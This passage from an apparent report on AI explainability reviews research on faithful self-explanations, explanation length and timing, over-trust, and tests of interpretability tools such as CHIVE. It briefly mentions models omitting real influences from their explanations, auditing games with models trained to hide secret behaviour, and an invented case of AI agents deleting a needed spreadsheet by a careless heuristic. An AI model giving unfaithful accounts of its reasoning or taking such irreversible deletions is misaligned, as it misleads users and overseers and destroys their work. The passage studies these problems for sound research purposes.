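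More recent work on the explanations models give when asked has had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a system's explanations helped other models predict its answers, but most of that benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation. Researchers still know much less about these after-the-fact explanations than about chains of thought.

### What a user can infer from a self-explanation

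An explanation that mentions an influence deserves a different amount of trust from one that omits it. Suppose 1,000 prompts contain a misleading line, which changes the model's answer in 200 cases, and the model's explanation wrongly cites the line in 3% of the other 800. The table compares a model whose explanations mention 25% of real influences, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, with one whose explanations mention 90%. All the figures except the 25% are invented.

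| | Acknowledges 25% | Acknowledges 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Line changed the answer, model mentions it | 50 | 180 |
| Line changed the answer, model does not mention it | 150 | 20 |
| Line had no effect, model blames it | 24 | 24 |
| Line had no effect, model does not mention it | 776 | 776 |
| Chance that the line changed the answer if the model mentions it | 68% | 88% |
| Chance that it did if the model does not mention it | 16% | 3% |

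Before reading any explanation, a user should think there is a 20% chance that the line changed the answer. With the less open model, a mention of the line raises this to 68%, but no mention lowers it only to 16%, which is almost no reassurance. The same omission by the more open model is good evidence that the line didn't change the answer. However, users rarely know which kind of model they have, and a model that is open about one type of influence may not mention another.

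If a model says it agreed with a user because the user seemed confident, the explanation is worth taking seriously, since training that favours pleasant explanations would tend to remove such statements. If the model gives a more respectable reason, such as that plants need nitrogen, the user can check whether it is true, but even a true reason does not show that the model used it.

For anything important, the user should ask the model what change to the prompt would have changed its answer, then try that change several times in new sessions. A programmer can do this in a few minutes. If the user can't run this test because the model acted on files or web pages that have since changed, they should treat its account as a suggestion about where to look in the activity record.

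## Whether brief and immediate explanations help people understand

A true explanation still fails if the person who asked for it does not understand it. Under IEEE 7001, explanations should be brief and immediate. Experiments with people have produced mixed evidence for brevity. They also suggest that passengers in automated cars prefer to hear the reason before the car acts rather than immediately afterwards.

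### Fuller explanations of a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) report the song-recommendation study that Miller described. They gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, up to eight songs each, along with paper sheets explaining the choices. The sheets varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they described). The researchers then scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the correct and incorrect statements that person made about the recommender.

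People with the soundest and most complete sheets got three of the top four scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. People whose sheets were sound but incomplete also did badly. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best, because they thought the fullest one might overload people.

Participants looked at the sheet headed "Why this song" for almost every song but seldom used the flow chart of the whole process. Yet half of those who did use it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. A user could therefore ask "why did you just do that?" many times without learning how the system works.

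With only four or five people in each group, the exact ranking of the versions is uncertain. The sessions also lasted up to two hours, and a researcher asked about each song. Few people would study a music app's explanations that closely at home.

### What extra length costs

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample to measure how much length makes explanations harder to use. They recruited 900 people online and analysed results from 367, mostly because the others failed practice questions. Participants read rules that an imaginary system used to recommend food or medicine to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing a fact would make it right or wrong.

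Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six seconds. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they probably took as long as they needed, which a nurse in the middle of a shift might not be able to do.

Fewer words did not always save time. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept in the rules had its own name and definition than when it was written out in full. "This was identifier anchoring" is shorter than "I went by the names max and min", but a programmer would have to learn the invented term first.

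### Longer explanations make people more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am not sure".

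Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in AI answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the extra explanation did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers compared each person's ratings of a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the correct answer got the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scores reached about 75% to 78% on the same measure.

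The phrases about uncertainty were more useful. Steyvers and colleagues used the same responses to simulate a system that said "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low. People's estimates then matched the models' accuracy much better. A short, honest statement of uncertainty may therefore help someone decide whether to believe an answer more than another paragraph of reasons would.

Those models are now old, but Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They showed 24 professionals 15 answers to reasoning questions, each with a step-by-step analysis of 42 to 150 words. In seven of the answers, they left the analysis intact but planted an error in the conclusion. Gemma's randomNum reply had a similar error, with mostly correct steps followed by a false summary.

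| Length of the answer | Wrong answers caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

The medium answers may have contained easier errors, because each question came with an answer of only one length and there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths. The intervals also overlap. These results therefore don't establish that about 70 words, the median length, is ideal.

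### Why there is no single best length

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers meant different things by "long" and "better". Kulesza and colleagues tested whether people understood the music recommender, and their fullest explanation was a set of sheets that took many minutes to study. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people knew when to believe an answer, and their long explanation was one paragraph. Someone learning a system needs more detail than someone deciding whether to accept one reply.

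Length is also hard to separate from content. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found no significant link between an explanation's word count and whether people made the sustainable choice. It argues that adjusting for length would be a mistake, because describing a benefit makes an explanation longer.

How an explanation is organised can affect comprehension even when reading time hardly changes. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) studied the order of explanations for recommendations. People typically viewed the explanations for about 40 seconds in every condition, but comprehension was about 86% in the best condition and between 70% and 74% in another. The lower-scoring condition did slightly better in one of the four situations tested.

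A word limit would therefore be a poor way to define "brief" more precisely. A more sensible rule is to give the cause the person asked about, say how certain it is, and let them ask for more. Kulesza and colleagues similarly suggest giving a concrete explanation first and explaining the general process on request.

### Before or after the car acts

Level 3 requires an answer after the event, but *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) points out that a system can also explain an event before or while it happens.

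*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) provides the clearest comparison of explanations given before an event with those given after it. The experiment's 32 participants each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated self-driving car at the University of Michigan. Three unexpected events happened on each drive, and the car always responded reasonably.

| Drive | When the car spoke | Example |
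|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Never | None |
| Before | 7 seconds before acting | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| After | Within 1 second of acting | "Emergency vehicle on shoulder, changed lanes." |
| Permission | Before acting, with a request for approval 7 seconds later | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

People gave the car the highest trust ratings when it gave explanations beforehand. Explanations given afterwards did not raise trust compared with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

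The messages in the "after" drive are close to what level 3 describes: they are a few words long, arrive within a second and connect the last action to a reason. The result would count against level 3 if its purpose were to build trust, but the experiment measured only attitudes and did not test whether participants understood why the car had changed lanes. The drives also used different events, which may partly explain the result.

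Later research has not filled this gap. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) reviewed the field in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* and reached the same conclusion about trust. They also warn that a car soon overwhelms people if it keeps explaining routine actions. Their classification lists about 55 user-centred articles on explanations given in advance and only six on explanations that people request afterwards. They say it is still unknown whether people need an explanation immediately after a critical event.

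This is a serious gap because people most want to know what happened after a dangerous event. The review's 2024 preprint cites a study in which people agreed more about the need for an explanation after a near-crash or emergency than during ordinary driving. Besides timing, *When2Talk* (2026) lists perceived risk, correctness, cultural context and driving difficulty as influences on how people judge a car's explanations, so a result from 32 people in Michigan may not apply everywhere.

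People who supervise a machine have reason to want an explanation early, because they need time to take it in before deciding whether to intervene. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a system for autonomous ships that simulates the ship's movements ahead of time and explains the predicted manoeuvre. An explanation of a turn already under way may come too late.

### What an immediate answer leaves out

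People's explanations of their own actions seem to lose little when given quickly. In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 experienced drivers explaining what they did on a route through Brisbane, either during the drive or afterwards while watching video of it. The median explanation was 13 words during the drive and 19 afterwards. In both cases, about 70% mentioned what might happen next, such as a car behind failing to stop.

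The comparison is not quite fair, because the later interviews focused on events that drivers had explained too briefly or could not safely discuss on the road. The comparison also cannot show whether the drivers' reasons were true or whether passengers would have understood them. Still, it gives little reason to think that a quick explanation has to be shallow.

A language model that answers at once also loses the chance to test its explanation. Karvonen and colleagues needed 60 responses to compare the original parameter names with "a" and "b". If each response took 12 seconds, running them one after another would take 12 minutes. A company could run all 60 at once and finish in about 12 seconds, but it would pay for 60 responses instead of one.

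Computing power would not solve the whole problem, because someone has to suspect the names first, and each rival idea needs its own set of responses.

A designer could show the model's first guess immediately, label it as untested, and replace it when the tests finish. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people would heed the label, since "I am not sure" clearly lowered participants' confidence. It is less clear whether people would come back for the tested answer.

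### Explanations that people accept too easily

People sometimes respond more to the form of a reason than to its content. In 1978 Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone with five pages to copy ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. About 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. A real reason did no better, at 94%. The empty reason stopped helping when the person had 20 pages, so people did consider the content of the reason when the favour was larger.

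Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in 2019 by giving 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. They found that the empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. Also in 2019, Mark Edmonds and colleagues studied a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. The explanations that increased people's trust the most did not correspond to the parts of the system that contributed most to the robot's performance.

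Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right. Similarly, Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which very detailed explanations led clinicians to rely too much on hospital software. Short or missing explanations prevented this but reduced trust.

More recent work with language models has found much the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow an AI system's predictions more often but did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of their decisions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people's response times longer and more variable, which would matter in an emergency.

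In Hong and Roth's study, volunteers who tried to predict GPT-4's answers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their accuracy changed by between −2 and +6 percentage points, depending on the type of follow-up question. A company that judged its explanations by asking users whether they now understood would have missed how little their accuracy changed.

### When explanations improved decisions

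*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a large benefit. People answered questions from the LSAT, the admissions test for US law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Its reported statistics imply a sample of only 80 to 90 people, about 20 for each type of help.

| Help that people received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction with an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |
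| The prediction with an explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| The prediction alone | 48.5% |
| The prediction with probabilities | 47.0% |

Only the language model's explanations helped people score higher than the model itself. They made people more likely to agree with correct predictions and to recover from wrong ones, though people still recovered less than half the time. People also rated these explanations highest for clarity and trust, so an explanation can be both well liked and useful.

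The explanations probably helped partly because readers could check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find a bad step. Steyvers and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that required specialist knowledge most participants lacked. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

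Readers' ability to check the explanations cannot be the whole reason they helped, because Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions. In the 2026 study, the expert explanations helped much less than the language model's, although readers could presumably check both. The way an explanation is written must matter too, but it is unclear from these results which features made the difference.

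The benefit may also not extend to level 3, which concerns what caused an answer rather than why it is correct. A reader can check an LSAT explanation against the question on the page, but a programmer would have to run Gemma again to check its account of its error.

### Which activity is the most recent?

All these experiments involved a single answer, recommendation or manoeuvre. When an agent has worked for hours, the system also has to choose which activity to explain.

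Suppose a company tells a team of AI agents to free up space on a shared drive. One agent plans the work, a second searches for files nobody needs, and a third deletes them. Three hours later, an employee notices that a budget spreadsheet has gone and asks, "Why did you just do that?" Each of these invented answers is short and could be true:

| Activity explained | Answer |
|---|---|
| The last step | "I deleted budget_old.xlsx because it was next on my list." |
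| The hand-off | "The search agent sent me a list without dates, and I deleted everything on it." |
| The plan | "We chose files with 'old' in their names instead of checking when anyone last used them." |
| The task | "You asked us to free up space, so we deleted 412 files." |

The literal meaning of "most recent activity" is the last step, which is the least useful answer here. The employee probably wants to know about the plan, even though the planning agent decided on it three hours earlier. The agent that deleted the file may not have any information about that decision, so it could give an honest and complete account of the information it had and still leave out the cause.

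Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems of this kind. Their answers point to several activities an explanation should cover, though the interviewers did not ask about this. One builder wanted to know what information the agents had fetched, how they had picked their tools, and why. This builder also called the interactions between agents "really important to figure out why something happened". Another wanted to see what information each agent had at every moment, because an error could enter there. In the example, a record of that information would show that the deleting agent never received any dates.

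The builders also distinguished between audiences. One said developers need detail to isolate a bug, while users need a clear summary of how the system works and its pros and cons. Another suggested showing the agents' messages as a scrollable group chat, or as a diagram if the agents followed a business process. A third thought it was too early to design transparency for ordinary users and would serve developers first.

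The "catch-22" in the title comes from a builder who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust but said customers first want proof that a system works. If the builder is right, companies may add explanations only after people depend on their agents. The interviews cannot show how common this is. They also cannot show which explanations would help users, because everyone interviewed built these systems.

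Miller's work on how people select causes suggests that, by default, the system should explain the smallest part of its work that includes the decision responsible for the surprise. The employee expected the agents to keep the spreadsheet, and they would have kept it if they had checked dates, so the answer should describe their choice to go by names. If the system cannot tell what surprised the person, it can ask whether they mean this file or the whole clean-up. Asking delays the answer slightly but makes it much more likely to be relevant.

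The answer should also avoid the team's internal vocabulary. "The orchestrator's retrieval sub-agent applied a filename heuristic" may be accurate, but it introduces several concepts at once. Lage and colleagues found that each new concept slowed readers more than an extra line did.

An explanation beforehand would be better than any of the four answers for actions that are hard to undo. The employee would see "We are about to delete 412 files with 'old' in their names" before the spreadsheet was deleted. Agents should probably save such messages for important steps, to avoid approval fatigue.

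## Whether tests of explanation quality agree

The choice of test often determines which explanation ranks best. Researchers first encountered this problem with feature attribution.

### Different rankings for the same prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal for which one method scored a past bankruptcy as counting towards refusal and another scored it as counting against.

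Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on models for four datasets. For a neural network that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. But two methods that scored whole regions of a photo had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. When the researchers asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses gave an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or no rule.

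Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement to methods that calculate different things, often because they compare the input with different reference points. When Maya's refused loan application is compared with that of an approved applicant who earned £38,000 and owed £6,000, she loses 16 points on income and 8 on debt, so income looks like the main reason. Debt does if the approved applicant earned £32,000 and owed £2,000, because she then loses 4 points on income and 24 on debt. Both rankings are correct for the reference point used. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report choices like this along with the scores.

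### Heat maps of a scrambled network

If methods disagree, a test might at least eliminate the bad ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) proposed a test that does not require knowing the right explanation. They took a network that recognised objects in photos and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A heat map that reflects what the network has learned should then change substantially.

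Maps from simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive influences, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a trained network.

This seemed a good reason to abandon guided backpropagation, but later work weakened the case. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's results depended on the task and data, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the check with a test that covers parts of a photo and measures how much the network's output changes. Guided backpropagation clearly beat simple gradients on that test, so the two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders.

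Binder and colleagues blame the randomisation check for the disagreement. Noisy maps score very well on it because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. A faithful map, meanwhile, may keep some of its structure after the weights change. If the unchanged lower layers don't respond to a patch of sky, the randomised layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both times. The check can still give reason to suspect a method, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

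### Three tests with three winners

Tests can disagree even when nothing is wrong with any of them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an invented model that has four inputs and gives a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations on three common tests:

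- Infidelity measures how far the explanation's numbers are from the actual changes in the score.
- Sufficiency keeps only the two inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. A small fall is good.
- Comprehensiveness removes those two inputs instead, so a large fall is good.

| Importance given to inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
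|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but its top two inputs alone give a score of only 1. This can happen because the inputs work in combination. Maya's lender just adds up points for each factor, so with a fixed reference applicant, the same explanation would do best on all three tests.

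Gemma's randomNum error also depends on a combination of two names. Suppose an explanation attributes the error to just one of them, min. Changing min alone almost eliminated the error, so the explanation does well on comprehensiveness. But the error was also uncommon when min was the only one of the two names left, so it does badly on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation claims. Saying that an error would not have occurred without the name `min` is different from saying that the name was enough to cause it, and only the first claim is true. Their main example is the notice US lenders send when they refuse a loan. Lenders must give accurate reasons, a duty that remained after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025. This duty narrows the choice of test but doesn't settle it,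 because the rules prescribe no single method for selecting the reasons.

This is a sensible way to resolve many of the conflicts, but it works only for explanations that contain a definite claim. A heat map doesn't show whether the highlighted pixels were necessary, sufficient or merely involved.

### How far recent comparisons agree

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explanation methods and 17 tests to models that read documents such as forms. Several of the faithfulness tests agreed moderately or strongly with each other. Occlusion, which hides part of the input to see what changes, did best overall, but many faithfulness tests also alter parts of the input, which may favour it. Saifullah and colleagues judged two tests unreliable, including a version of the infidelity test.

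*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses a test closer to simulatability. The test builds a predictor from each explanation and evaluates that predictor on new data. Its rankings of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.43 with the rankings from infidelity and 0.45 with those from another faithfulness test. A developer who switched tests would therefore often choose a different method.

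Small decisions within a test can also change its results. Tests that delete pixels must replace them with something, such as noise or a plausible filling, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that rankings of explanation methods were highly sensitive to this choice. In tests of chain of thought, according to Young, changing only the classifier used to detect whether a model has acknowledged a hint can shift the measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

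### How CHIVE finds behaviour to explain

Most tests of language models' explanations use a cause that researchers planted, such as a hint. Karvonen and colleagues wanted causes that nobody had planted, and built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them. It produced the randomNum case. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
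2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model answers the fixed question for every response.
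4. **Verify.** A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the evaluation data, the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8.

In one case, a request for a light comedy produced a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When "love" replaced "hooked on", the story remained a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the resulting explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each edit into a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out anything in between. For example, renaming max and min to a and b gives a true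 claim. The false claims are usually plausible, because the agent chose to test those edits.

The gap between 15 and 50 keeps most chance variation out of the labels, but it also excludes moderate effects, which may be common in practice. The researchers also dropped claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not reproduce in a second run.

### Three tools that did not help

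Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test tools that read a network's internal activity:

- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into features, each with a short label.

A predictor model estimated the probability that a claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one tool as well. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

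| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers varied the number of tool uses and rewrote the instructions.

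The predictors did take the tools into account, which sometimes helped. For example, Gemma had recommended using a model that cannot generate text for a chatbot. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot, so the predictor correctly judged that a reminder about chatbots would change nothing.

In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly forecast that changing the default would make no difference.

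### Why the tools passed one test and failed another

The same kinds of tools had done well in "auditing games", in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a secret behaviour and an investigator tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues think these games are easier because the secret looks out of place. For example, the internal activity of a model trained to hide a word may represent that word even though nobody has mentioned it.

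The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. The predictor needs information about which part of the prompt mattered, and the tools rarely provide this. Of 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, only 3 (0.6%) had autoencoder descriptions that identified the edited feature as the cause. The descriptions often mentioned both the feature and the behaviour without explaining how they were connected, so the predictor had to guess.

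Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas to test, not as proof. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the autoencoder had suggested a cause. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Without access to the network, the models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 out of 10 attempts. This weakens the defence, but four cases are too few to reject it. The tools could still help researchers search many conversations for behaviour that nobody has noticed.

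The negative result has other limits. The researchers let the predictors read internal activity but not change it, since changing it would come close to running the experiment. This rule excluded the method Lindsey and colleagues used to test their account of how Claude adds numbers. The information the predictors needed might also be in the network's weights, which these tools do not read. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edits.

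The test's largest limitation is that anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need the tools. The tools matter most when editing the prompt can't settle the question, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a stand-in for such cases. Failing it is a bad sign, but a tool that is poor at linking a prompt to a behaviour might still be good at detecting a suspicion.

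### Training models to predict and to explain

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8.

The models also improved on planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user asked whether someone had behaved badly and added an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that its answer would change without the opinion. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved too, but still predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where there was one.

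Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described effects that were often wrong. A company that tested these explanations only with a weak predictor would conclude that the training had worked.

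These results conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which every model's explanations helped predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, since the earlier study mostly used yes/no decisions about records and theirs used strange behaviour in open-ended conversations. The new results also don't support the earlier study's suggestion that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same data about each other, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

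### Judging models by their consistency

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should judge and train language models by whether their responses are consistent with one another. It proposes scoring several responses as a group, for example with 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. If a model says that it would refuse one request but not another, a developer can send it both requests and check whether it does what it said.

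Comparing a model's description of its behaviour with what it actually does is attractive because nobody has to know the right explanation in advance. If the two don't match, the developer can train the model either to describe its behaviour better or to behave as it described.

An explanation can be consistent with a model's behaviour and still name the wrong cause. Suppose a lender's model refuses people from a certain postcode, but the explanation it generates is that it refuses people with short credit histories. If everyone tested from that postcode has a short history, the explanation will fit every refusal. Testing an applicant from the postcode with a long history would show that it is false.

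Changing a model's behaviour to match its description can also do harm. If Gemma's description were that it relies on parameter names, training could make this true by making Gemma rely on names more often, but Gemma would then make more mistakes.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge several of these dangers. A model might avoid contradictions by giving very cautious answers, so they recommend combining consistency training with ordinary helpfulness training. They warn that people who judge consistency may be misled by persuasive reasons, and that consistency alone does not guarantee honesty. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. Their proposal is still useful for finding bad explanations, because a description that contradicts the model's behaviour must be wrong.

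### A worked check for a level 3 explanation

An assessor could use the same idea to check more than whether an explanation function is present. The check below is an illustration and is not part of IEEE 7001 or any other standard. It uses CHIVE's thresholds and the results Karvonen and colleagues published for randomNum.

Suppose a user asks Gemma why it gave the wrong range, and it replies, "I went by the parameter names max and min instead of tracing the arithmetic." Before testing this explanation, the assessor writes down a prediction that renaming the parameters to a and b, with nothing else changed, will lower the error rate by at least 50 percentage points. The assessor also writes down how to recognise the error and how many responses to collect. This prevents anyone from adjusting the prediction to fit the result.

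The assessor then collects 30 responses to each version of the prompt and compares them:

```
error rate with max and min = 26 ÷ 30 = 87%
error rate with a and b     =  1 ÷ 30 =  3%
shift                       = 25 ÷ 30 = 83 percentage points
```

The prediction holds. With samples of this size, a 95% interval for the shift is about 62 to 92 points, so the shift is very unlikely to have exceeded 50 points by chance.

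The assessor should also try a bad explanation, to make sure that the check can reject it. For example, if the rest of the long script caused the error, the error would become much rarer when the function appears alone. It does not, so a reply from Gemma that gave this cause would fail the check.

The successful check shows that the names strongly affected this model's answers to this prompt. It also supports the explanation of a single wrong reply. The model gave 26 wrong answers in 30 responses with the original names, but would be expected to give only about one with neutral names, so the names probably caused any given one of the 26 errors.

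The check does not test the second half of the sentence, the false claim that Gemma skipped the arithmetic. The assessor would have to read the responses to notice that this claim is false. The check also does not show how the names caused the error. Gemma might have treated them as a description of the function, or it might have associated them with the standard function that uses the same names. Under either explanation, replacing the names with a and b should remove the error.

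In another edit, which used the names upper and lower, the error rate fell by 30 points to 57%. That fall is between the two thresholds, so the result is inconclusive, but it suggests that names that merely imply limits cause some errors, though fewer than max and min do.

One successful check is also weak evidence about Gemma's explanations in general, particularly since Claude Opus 4.6 worked out this explanation. To assess the explanation function, someone would have to collect Gemma's own replies to many such questions and report how many of their predictions held. Replies that predict nothing, such as "I made a mistake", should count as failures, because otherwise a system could improve its score by being vague.
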